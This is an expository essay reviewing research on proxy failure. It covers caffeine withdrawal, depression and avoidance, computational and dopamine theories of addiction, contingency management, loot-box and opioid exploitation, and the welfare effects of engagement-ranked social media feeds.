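Rogers and colleagues (2010) gave caffeine or a placebo to 379 people who had gone without caffeine overnight. Regular consumers felt less alert and had more headaches on the placebo. Caffeine raised their alertness only to about the level of people who rarely consumed caffeine and had received the placebo. Much of the benefit of a regular drinker's morning coffee therefore seems to be relief from overnight withdrawal. The same group later found that caffeine still made regular consumers physically faster, so relief isn't the whole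 benefit.

Valentine's explanation of how the body adapts is less certain. Long-term caffeine use increases the number of some adenosine receptors in rats, but Holtzman and colleagues (1991) doubted that this could explain the tolerance they observed.

The effects of stopping are also modest for most people. Juliano and Griffiths (2004) reviewed experiments on caffeine withdrawal and found that about half of participants got headaches and 13% had significant distress or trouble functioning. Symptoms usually lasted two to nine days. Many people drink the same two or three cups a day for decades, which doesn't fit the idea of an arms race well, as Valentine partly acknowledges.

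### What research says about depression

Valentine goes much too far in writing, with some caveats, that depression and anxiety are "totally direct results of adaptive entropy", and that every case of depression that comes to mind involves forcing some conclusion. Interferon-alpha, a drug once widely used against hepatitis C, causes depression in many patients who were not depressed before. A meta-analysis by Udina and colleagues (2012) found that about a quarter of patients given the drug developed major depression within 24 weeks. Twin studies also attribute a little over a third of the variation in risk of depression to genetic differences.

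A weaker version of the claim has some support. People who find it easier to give up unattainable goals tend to have slightly better wellbeing. A meta-analysis by Barlow and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.19 between wellbeing and finding new goals to pursue.

Treatment results support the loop better than they support Valentine's remedy. Behavioural activation treats avoidance as one of the things that sustain depression. A depressed person cancels plans, feels relieved, and loses another chance to enjoy something. The therapist helps them schedule worthwhile activities and do them even when they don't feel like it. Richards and colleagues (2016) compared behavioural activation with cognitive behavioural therapy in 440 depressed adults and found it no less effective. The treatment includes some listening, since patients and therapists discuss which activities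 matter, but patients also have to act against their mood.

Valentine similarly claims that a habit plan such as "when I get home, I will go for a run" should need no effort if the person truly wants to run, and should provoke resistance if they don't. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) found that such plans helped people reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests. But many of those goals were short-term, so the result does not rule out the later burnout Valentine describes.

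### When avoidance is sensible

Avoidance is the right response to real danger. Krypotos and colleagues give the example of staying out of a building after a major earthquake. Staying out keeps the person away from the danger itself, and going in to test whether the fear is justified could kill them.

Removing only the signal also makes sense if the cause will go away by itself or nobody can change it. A person with a cold loses nothing by treating the headache. Suls and Fletcher (1985) combined studies of how people cope with stress and found that avoidance tended to work better in the short run, and attention to the problem in the long run.

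Pushing people to confront their distress can even make it worse. Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned burn patients either to a session in which they went over the accident and their feelings about it or to no session. Thirteen months later, 26% of those assigned to the session had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others. The session group had started with somewhat worse burns and more distress, which may explain part of the difference.

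Relief can also give people time to deal with the cause. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* cites evidence that patients are more willing to begin exposure treatment if they can keep some of their safety habits. A tired driver needs sleep, but coffee may keep them awake until they can stop. Sharwood and colleagues (2013) compared long-distance lorry drivers in Australia who had recently crashed with others who had not, and found that drivers who used caffeine to stay awake had 63% lower odds of a crash.

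In other cases, the choice depends on cost. Suppose a machine jams once a week, clearing the jam takes an hour, and a proper repair takes 20 hours. If the factory will scrap the machine in ten weeks, clearing the jams is cheaper. If it will keep the machine for a year, the repair saves 32 hours. Now suppose that each jam wears the machine and makes the next one take 10% longer to clear. After n weeks the total is

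(1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1 hours,

which passes 20 in the twelfth week and reaches about 1,400 by the end of the year. The early weeks look almost the same in both cases, so a worker who clears each jam without recording how long it took will have trouble telling them apart.

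## Addiction as a failure of the brain's signal of value

While coffee weakens a signal of tiredness, cocaine and nicotine act on a signal the brain uses to learn what is worth doing again. One family of theories explains addiction by what happens to that signal. Researchers have no agreed definition of addiction, but they usually mean that someone keeps taking a drug despite serious harm or a wish to stop. Valentine uses the word more broadly, for almost any habitual distraction from discomfort.

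People can persist in something at great sacrifice without being addicted to it. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, points out that people will give up almost anything for oxygen, and that the public admired the gymnast Kerri Strug for vaulting on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics. He adopts the term "harmful dysfunction", meaning that some system isn't working as it should and that a society considers the result bad enough to change.

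### Learning from surprises

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Redish gives the example of a drinks machine. If the machine delivers two cans for the price of one, the customer becomes more willing to use it again. If it delivers nothing, the customer becomes less willing. If it delivers one can, as expected, the customer still enjoys the drink but learns nothing new about the machine.

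Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found a similar pattern in the dopamine cells of monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the burst came at the cue instead of at the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, the cells briefly fired less than usual. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognised this as the error signal in temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists had developed to train machines by trial and error.

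The rule V + a(R − V), which described dogs learning about shocks, also works for rewards. If the reward R is 1, the learning speed a is 0.5 and the expected value V starts at 0, then V rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches 1 as the error, R − V, shrinks to zero.

### Raising the signal without the benefit

John and colleagues apply their scheme of regulators and agents to this system. The goal is the person's fitness or wellbeing. The brain cannot work out all of an action's effects on that goal, so it relies on a rough estimate of value. The regulator is a circuit that links the prefrontal cortex to deeper regions such as the basal ganglia and sets priorities among possible behaviours. The agents are neural representations of actions and things, such as eating an apple or lighting a cigarette. These representations compete for credit, and a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections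 of those that seem to have led to it.

The account therefore contains two proxies: the strength of a representation's connections, which is a stored estimate of its value, and the dopamine burst, which corrects that estimate. Eating when hungry nourishes the body and also produces dopamine. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically without nourishing the body, so the dopamine, like the tail of a rat that someone has released, is present without the thing it stands for. The correction is then wrong, and repeated use builds the error into the estimate. This failure involves no cheating, and it occurs because natural selection could not prepare the system for every chemical that people would find or make.

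According to John and colleagues, long-term use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs a larger dose and other activities lose some of their value. In *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, Smith describes a study by Anna Konova and colleagues, who found that the brains of people with cocaine addiction encoded prediction errors more weakly than other people's brains did, because they registered the received reward less well. The study compared people who were already addicted with others, so it cannot show whether the difference arose before or after the drug use.

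The evidence that drugs cause a surge of dopamine is also stronger for some drugs than for others. Nutt and colleagues (2015) reviewed human brain scans and found that stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine reliably released dopamine, while results for opioids and cannabis were weak or inconsistent.

### Redish's model

Redish had put a version of this idea into mathematical form in 2004, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. Suppose an animal leaves situation S₀ and enters situation S₁ after a delay d. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the prediction error is

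δ = γᵈ[R(S₁) + V(S₁)] − V(S₀),

where R is the reward on arrival, V the learned value of a situation, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes delayed rewards count for less. The animal then adds a fixed fraction of δ to V(S₀). Redish assumed that a drug adds a dopamine surge D that learning can never cancel:

δ = max{γᵈ[R(S₁) + V(S₁)] − V(S₀) + D(S₁), D(S₁)}.

The second term in the braces keeps the error from falling below D, however high the learned value already is. Suppose the drug has an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.2, the speed of learning is 0.5, the delay is negligible, and nothing of value follows the dose. The learned value then changes as follows.

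| Trials | Ordinary reward | Drug, without the floor | Drug, with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 10.75 |

With the floor, every dose adds at least 0.1 to the value, so the value rises without limit. If the floor is removed, the value settles at 1.2 and the drug is only a slightly better reward. The model's account of addiction therefore depends on both the floor and the extra dopamine.

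In the model, people first take the drug for its ordinary reward, but the small extra term gradually becomes the main reason they take it. An alternative can still compete, though less so as doses accumulate. If the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its value, someone with an alternative worth 2 would choose the drug 37% of the time after four doses and 84% of the time after a hundred. Redish's simulated drug users responded about half as strongly to a rise in the drug's cost as to a rise in the cost of a natural reward. He inferred that vouchers for staying off a drug should work, but best early on.

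Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value grows forever, since the brain compensates for repeated exposure. He ran another version in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. With that change, the surges in the example could add at most about 10 in total, still ten times the drug's ordinary reward.

### Testing the model in rats

The model predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug. Aragona and colleagues (2009) found both in rats, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation.

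Redish's model also wrongly predicted that drugs would not produce an effect called blocking. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then appears together with the tone, the animal learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. In the model a drug always produces an error, so the animal should keep learning and the light should acquire value too.

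Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in rats that poked their noses into a hole for cocaine. One group heard a tone with each injection for five sessions, while another received injections without it. Both groups then got the tone and a light together. When the rats could later press a lever to switch on the light, only those that had not heard the tone in the first sessions would work for it. The tone had blocked learning about the light, as it would have with food.

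Marks and colleagues (2010) also found evidence against the model. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. According to the model, any dose should have raised the remaining lever's value. The results did not fit this prediction, and Redish accepts that they count against his equation.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine may be a poor test because it inhibits the firing of dopamine cells, even though it keeps released dopamine active for longer. Nicotine increases the cells' bursts, so the researchers compared nicotine with food. Rats could press one lever that turned on the second cue and another that did nothing. With food, rats made 69% of their presses on the cue lever when blocking was impossible and 59%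 when it was possible, so blocking had occurred. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, which did not differ significantly.

Redish counts this as support, especially because the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did seem to learn about the second cue. The support is weak because neither group of nicotine rats pressed the lever for the second cue significantly more than chance, and an experiment cannot show that blocking is absent unless the unblocked animals learn about the second cue. The strong responders were also only seven rats, which Jaffe and colleagues selected because they had pressed most for the first cue. The same lever was active in both tests, so a rat that preferred that side would have scored well in both.

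Experiments that control dopamine cells directly give the general idea better support. Rats normally learn little about a new cue when another cue already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used light to activate rats' dopamine cells as an expected sugar reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the new cue. Pascoli and colleagues (2018) let mice stimulate their own dopamine cells by pressing a lever. More than half kept pressing even when it sometimes brought a shock, while the rest largely stopped.

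An artificial burst of dopamine can teach an animal to overvalue something, but cocaine does not do this automatically with every dose. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), Dezfouli and colleagues propose that long-term use raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal. Their model allows blocking to occur with cocaine. Panlilio and colleagues had already published their result, so fitting it is less impressive than predicting it would have been.

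### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that dopamine, often called a pleasure chemical, has more to do with pursuit than with pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can observe what they like without making them work for it. Changing dopamine levels affected how hard the rats worked for a reward but not these expressions. Changing opioid activity in the brain did affect the expressions. Similarly, when doctors in the 1960s let patients stimulate their own brains with electrodes, the spots they stimulated most were not always the ones they found most pleasant.

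*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the theory that grew out of such results. According to the theory, dopamine produces "wanting", and in some people repeated drug use makes the system behind it more sensitive without necessarily increasing "liking". A smoker can therefore crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less.

This supports the proxy account by showing that the signal and the enjoyment can separate. But it also describes a faster process than the slow learning in Redish's equation. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a lever appeared, extremely salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it,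 before they had tasted salt in their new state. A stored value that changes only after a new reward would still have been negative. The rats' wanting must have combined what they had learned with what their bodies now needed.

The evidence that drugs sensitise the dopamine system in people is mixed. Boileau and colleagues (2006) gave ten healthy men three doses of amphetamine and found that a further dose released more dopamine than the first had, even a year later. But Volkow and colleagues (1997) found that people with a cocaine addiction released less dopamine than normal. Defenders of the theory reply that sensitisation depends on the setting, and that a hospital scanner is very different from the places where people take cocaine.

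Many patients with Parkinson's disease take drugs that imitate dopamine. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17% of those taking such drugs, compared with 7% of the others. Most patients on the drugs were unaffected, but these figures suggest that altering the dopamine signal can create strong desires for things other than the drug.

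### Withdrawal and relief

George Koob and Michel Le Moal's theory of addiction focuses on the unpleasant side of drug use. It builds on Solomon and Corbit's (1974) idea that the body responds to a drug's effect with an opposing one, which grows with repeated use and fades slowly. Suppose a first dose improves someone's mood by 5 points and the opposing process lowers it by 1. If the opposing process grows to 5 points, a dose only brings the person back to normal, and without one their mood is 5 points below normal. They now take the drug for relief, which makes this an avoidance routine. It also shifts the burden, because each dose helps to maintain the state that the next one relieves.

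Ahmed and Koob (1998) gave some rats access to cocaine for one hour a day and others for six. Intake stayed steady in the one-hour group and climbed in the six-hour group. In later experiments at the same laboratory, rats whose intake climbed also needed a stronger electric current to find brain stimulation rewarding, as if their reward system had become less responsive. Methadone for heroin users and nicotine patches for smokers work partly by preventing withdrawal.

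Relief from withdrawal explains relapse less well. Grimm and colleagues (2001) trained rats to press a lever for cocaine, then took the cocaine away and tested how much they would press for a cue that had accompanied it. The rats' pressing increased over the next two months, although acute withdrawal would have faded by then. Conversely, many patients who take opioids for pain have withdrawal symptoms when they stop but never seek the drug. Koob and Le Moal respond to the rat result by arguing that low mood and sensitivity to stress can last for months.

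In Redish's model, the signal of benefit is too high, while Koob and Le Moal describe a person whose normal state has become worse. The proxy account covers both errors, since John and colleagues include the loss of sensitivity, but it does not by itself show which matters more for a particular drug or person. The difference affects treatment, because a medicine that removes withdrawal would do little about a learned craving.

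### Rational addiction

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988) rejected the assumption that an addict is making a mistake. In their model, past use makes further use more enjoyable but also does harm, and people weigh both effects when deciding whether to use. Someone becomes addicted if the growing enjoyment outweighs the harm, given how much they care about the future.

This theory predicts that addicts will buy less when the price rises, contrary to the popular picture of an addict who will pay any price. Gallet and List (2003) averaged many estimates and found that a 10% increase in the price of cigarettes reduces consumption by about 5%. The theory also predicts that smokers will cut down today if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found this pattern in American cigarette sales. But Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same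 kind of test to other goods and found that milk looked more addictive than cigarettes, so passing the test is weak evidence for the theory.

John and colleagues object that if whatever people choose counts as what they prefer, nobody can choose against their own interests. The theory then rules out a failure of the brain's proxy by assumption. Their alternative needs evidence of people's preferences that is independent of their choices. Gruber and Mullainathan (2005) provided some by comparing reported happiness before and after changes in cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada. Higher taxes increased happiness among people who were likely to smoke. Becker and Murphy's fully rational smoker should be worse off, since the tax only makes a chosen pleasure more expensive.

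As with the peacock's tail, whether addiction counts as a failure depends on the goal used to judge it. In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Pernu pointed out that addiction is a success if judged by the dopamine system's goal. John and colleagues accept this, but they judge addiction by the wellbeing of the whole person. By that standard, someone who knows the risks of smoking and honestly prefers to smoke would not count as a failure.

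### Choice, delay and better alternatives

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains addiction by the way people value delayed rewards. Under the earlier formula, V = A/(1 + kD), a preference can reverse as the rewards get closer. Suppose k is 1 per day, a cigarette is worth 4, and not smoking it brings a benefit worth 10 two days later. A week in advance, the cigarette has a value of 4/8 = 0.5 and the benefit has a value of 10/10 = 1, so the smoker plans to refuse. Once the cigarette is in hand, its value is 4 and the benefit's is only 3.3, so the smoker lights it. If value instead fell by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, the preference would never reverse.

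In his commentary on John and colleagues' article, Ainslie argues that addictions are rewarding in the same way as good choices and differ only in when the rewards come. If he is right, addiction is local optimisation, and nothing is wrong with the brain's signal of value. The proxy account adds an explanation of why drugs in particular are so tempting. But many people postpone saving or exercise because of when the rewards come, without any drug raising their dopamine.

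The psychologist Gene Heyman, in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), emphasises that most addicts eventually stop. Robins and colleagues followed American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics in Vietnam, and only about 12% became addicted again in the three years after they came home. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a national survey that 84% of people dependent on nicotine stop meeting the criteria for dependence at some point, as do 91% of those dependent on alcohol and 99% of those dependent on cocaine, half of whom do so within about five years. Surveys like this miss people who have died or are in prison, so the true rates are probably lower.

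Rats too can usually be drawn away from drugs. In one kind of test, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose of cocaine, twice for the second and four times for the third, doubling until the eleventh dose takes 1,024 presses. Rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between a lever for each, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish suspects that the two tests engage different decision systems. A minority of rats choose the cocaine, and these also put up with shocks to get it. If people are similar, an account based on what drugs do to everyone's dopamine leaves out much of what separates addicts from other users.

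Trials of contingency management, in which patients receive vouchers or prizes for staying off a drug, give the most direct evidence on choice in addiction. Higgins and colleagues (1994) randomly assigned 40 people with cocaine dependence to counselling with or without vouchers. The voucher group averaged 11.7 consecutive weeks of abstinence, compared with 6.0 for the other group. Petry and colleagues (2005) tested prizes among 415 stimulant users at eight community clinics. Of those offered prizes, 19% stayed abstinent throughout the 12 weeks of treatment, compared with 5% of the others.

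Like the government in Hanoi, such programmes pay for a proxy, in this case a clean urine sample. This proxy is fairly reliable because staff usually watch patients provide the sample and test often enough to catch most drug use.

Modest prizes would not help if addiction removed all control. Still, four in five patients in Petry's prize group did not stay abstinent for 12 weeks. The results fit Heyman's view, but they also fit Redish's model, in which a better alternative always has some effect. The benefit may fade after treatment. Benishek and colleagues (2014) found no advantage for prizes six months after treatment, but in a combined analysis of 23 trials of vouchers and prizes, Ginley and colleagues (2021) found 22% higher odds of abstinence about six months after the payments ended.

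In *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, Holton and Berridge (2014) look for a position between the two. They accept that people have little direct control over their dopamine systems, but deny that this leaves them unable to control the behaviour those systems prompt. They compare this with perception, where a person cannot stop a straight stick in water from looking bent but can still decide not to act as if it were.

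### A body with several needs

Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, objects to the idea that people maximise pleasure. Organisms keep themselves stable in changing conditions, often by acting before a need arises, and they balance several needs at once. Biologists call this allostasis. A glass of water is worth much more to a thirsty person than to someone who has just drunk three. Sacco adds that people seek things like meaning, autonomy and connection, which are not simply amounts of pleasure.

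Even drug use can look like regulation. Redish describes a model by Tsibulsky and Norman (1999) in which a rat presses for cocaine whenever the amount in its body falls below a set level. Suppose that level is 1 unit and the amount halves every 10 minutes. A dose of 1 unit then lasts 10 minutes, but a dose of half a unit lasts only about 6, so the rat presses more often for the smaller dose, as real rats do. A rat that wanted as much cocaine as possible would not wait between doses. The model explains steady use better than escalating use, so later researchers added learning to it.

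Sacco's main target is economics, and he treats drugs that hijack dopamine as an example of proxy failure, so his objection largely supports John and colleagues. They welcome it, but note that neither his commentary nor their own article explains in detail how to stop companies from selling highly addictive products. They also draw on his objection to contrast a body, which has to balance needs that may conflict, with a market, which rewards the amount people consume.

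The objection defeats any version of the theory in which pleasure is the goal and dopamine measures it. John and colleagues avoid this problem because they treat wellbeing or fitness as the goal. A single scale of value is also compatible with the objection, because a person who needs both water and sleep still has to choose which to get first. But the scale must change with the state of the body, as it did for the rats that suddenly needed salt, and the simple form of Redish's model has no term for that state.

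### Gambling and other routes

Gambling involves no drug, so the review *Disordered gambling* objects that Redish's original model gives drugs a unique power to cause addiction. The review also says that tests of the model in people have had unclear results.

Redish broadened his theory in a model he published with colleagues in 2007. In the model, gamblers learn from a win that a situation is valuable, but after a loss they decide that it was a different kind of situation. They might blame the loss on a change of dealer. Losses therefore do little to reduce the value gamblers have learned from wins. The simulated gamblers were also especially sensitive to near misses and surprising wins.

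He now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes, one of which is habit. If a rat learns to press a lever for cheese and the cheese later makes it sick, the rat stops pressing if it is still planning but continues if it is acting from habit. Several drugs push animals towards habit. In *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, Keramati and Gutkin (2012) model how a drug could raise the value of an action in the circuits for habits while its value in conscious judgement stays low. This would explain why people take drugs they sincerely say they don't want.

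Habit cannot explain all drug use, though. Someone who robs a shop to pay for heroin is carrying out a plan, and a teenager who starts smoking to look attractive has a false belief about the consequences. Redish infers that treatment should depend on which fault a person has, and that drug use alone does not identify the fault. This is plausible, but a theory that allows for so many faults can explain almost any case after the fact. It needs tests that identify a person's fault in advance and show that treatment matched to that fault works better.

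### Stumbling on a flaw or being led to it

David Manheim, who defined the four mechanisms of Goodhart's law with Garrabrant, distinguishes two ways of getting hooked on a drug. He calls it addiction when someone decides to try heroin and gets hooked, and exploitation when a dealer hooks an unsuspecting child with a free sample. The two users may behave identically afterwards, but the dealer looked for a weakness and profited from it.

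Manheim's main example is the loot box, a pack of random virtual items that video game companies sell to players. The game holds the player's attention, and the box adds a gamble. Players might never have started if they had known they would spend $1,000 and six months on the game. Manheim also suggests that snack companies design their products to make people eat more than they intended. Compulsive use of apps may be a similar case.

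Manheim expects exploitation to do more damage, because a person acting alone makes only limited mistakes, while a seller can keep testing for better ways to trigger them. This is adversarial Goodhart, in which optimisation pressure is added from outside. A drug can kill its user whether or not anyone promoted it, so Manheim is too optimistic in suggesting that people are probably safe when nobody is exploiting them. Many cases involve both exploitation and a person's own mistakes. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more serious gambling problems spent more on loot boxes, but loot boxes may attract people who already have gambling problems as well as cause new problems.

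The introduction of the opioid painkiller OxyContin in the United States in 1996 shows how much a seller can matter. Five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on special multi-copy forms, so the manufacturer expected low sales there and marketed the drug less. Alpert and colleagues (2022) found that these states received much less OxyContin and that their overdose deaths rose more slowly over the following decades. The difference continued after the states abandoned the forms, which suggests that the forms' direct effect on doctors does not fully explain it. People in all fifty states had the same kind of dopamine system, so a theory of that system alone could not have predicted that deaths would rise more slowly in these five.

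## When services optimise engagement or approval

Online services can search for people's weaknesses on a much larger scale than a drug company can, and may find them even if nobody intends it. Many services choose what to show by predicting what will hold each user's attention. They use engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, time spent or return visits, as a proxy for the benefit the user gets. Chatbot developers can also optimise approval, which they record when a user presses a thumbs-up button.

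### How a feed learns what to show

A social media company records how its users respond to posts and trains a model on those records. The model estimates the probability p of each kind of response a user might make to a new post. The company gives each kind a weight w, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The user's responses to those posts then become new training data. The company also runs A/B tests, in which it gives a random group of users a changed version of the service and compares how much they use it with how much a group on the existing version does.

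Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe the ranking Twitter used in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In the weights Twitter published that spring, a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, and a 2% chance of liking a political insult and a 3% chance of replying to it. On these two responses alone, the photo scores 0.12 and the insult 0.42, so the insult ranks higher.

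Twitter's formula also subtracted 74 for negative feedback, such as asking to see less of something. A 0.5% chance of that response would rank the insult below the photo. The proxy therefore included some displeasure, but only from users who gave such feedback.

### Two selves with one phone

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how engagement can rise while users benefit less, even if a company cares only about their welfare. It compares the company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest who emptied the bowl may have been hoping the host would take it away.

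In their model, a user looks at one item after another. The user's reflective self gets an average value v from each item while still interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the interest continues with probability q. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p it moves straight on to the next item, and the reflective self can leave only when this doesn't happen. The expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are

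T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted to see. The second covers the items shown after the user has lost interest, each of which leaves the user worse off by W. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if S would be negative.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and the company gradually makes its content harder to put down.

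| Chance p that the impulsive self continues | Items per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | None, since the user stays away | 0 (−4 if the user had opened the app) |

The company sees sessions grow from 10 items to 15, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

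Better content also lengthens sessions. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 14/15, the user again sees 15 items on average, but gets a benefit of 7.5. A company that knows only session length cannot tell a benefit of 7.5 from zero.

Often the same change makes content both more tempting and more enjoyable. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions are nearly twice their original length. Engagement and benefit rise together at first, but pushing engagement further produces a strong Goodhart effect.

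The modellers chose to treat the reflective self's wishes as what the user really wants. They also assumed that users predict their own behaviour correctly, and so never open an app that would leave them worse off than staying away. In this model, optimisation can therefore remove all the benefit of a service, but it can't do net harm. It could do net harm only if people misjudged the service or returned for some reason the model omits, such as habit.

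### How much use comes from habit and poor self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit and self-control in about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. The study tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from that use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that. Habit would produce this pattern, because using an app less today makes people want to use it less tomorrow.

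The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, which in most cases they could not override on the spot. Nobody paid them to use it, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People who only used their phones as much as they wanted would have no reason to set such limits. People in the control group underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, so they seem to have known about most of the problem.

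From these results, the researchers estimate that poor self-control causes 31% of use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is higher than the 22 minutes a day that the limits saved because, in their model, each lapse also strengthens the habit. It depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade, and the participants volunteered for the study early in the coronavirus pandemic.

Participants paid to cut down on their app use reported better concentration, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. People can regret the time they spend on an app even if it doesn't make them measurably unhappy.

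### What happens when people leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), researchers paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 US elections. About 1,700 people took part, including a control group who kept their accounts. Those who left Facebook gained an hour a day, and spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing, on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they used the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

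A much larger study found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both services, took part in the research but could not block publication. The researchers paid 27% of the participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

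An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, four to seven times as much as these breaks did. Leaving Instagram had a larger effect (0.111) among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

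The effect may have been small partly because people switched to other apps. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The Instagram result therefore mostly compares Instagram with services like TikTok and YouTube, which also compete for attention.

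A break of a few weeks can't show what years of use do, or what would happen if everybody left together. A student who leaves a service misses the parties that friends arrange there, but if the friends left too, they would arrange the parties somewhere else. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) came closer to measuring a collective effect by studying Facebook's arrival at American colleges, one after another, in 2004 and 2005. They estimate that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a feed that ranked posts by engagement can't have caused that harm.

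Both deactivation studies recruited adults who were willing to leave for money, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the 2020 experiment. In 2023 a coalition of American states sued Meta, alleging that it had harmed young people, and Utah sued TikTok, alleging that it had addicted children. These allegations are not court findings, and experiments on adults can neither confirm nor refute them.

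Deactivation studies also compare a service with no service, while the comparison that matters most for proxy failure is between different rankings of the same feed. A feed could be better than nothing and still be much worse than it would be with a different ranking. It could also be bad for people for reasons unrelated to its ranking.

### One ranking against another

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to compare two rankings of tweets. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each had come from.

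The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier. When Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18.

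By users' own account, engagement was a weak proxy for what they wanted on Twitter as a whole and a misleading one for politics. The study covers only one moment, and people may rate twenty tweets in a survey differently from how they would judge them while scrolling. Lasting effects on attitudes are also harder to find. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in political polarisation.

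### Does use show what people want?

The simplest defence of optimising engagement is that people are free to close the app. If they keep using it, they presumably prefer it to the alternatives, and a researcher who disagrees may be imposing their own taste.

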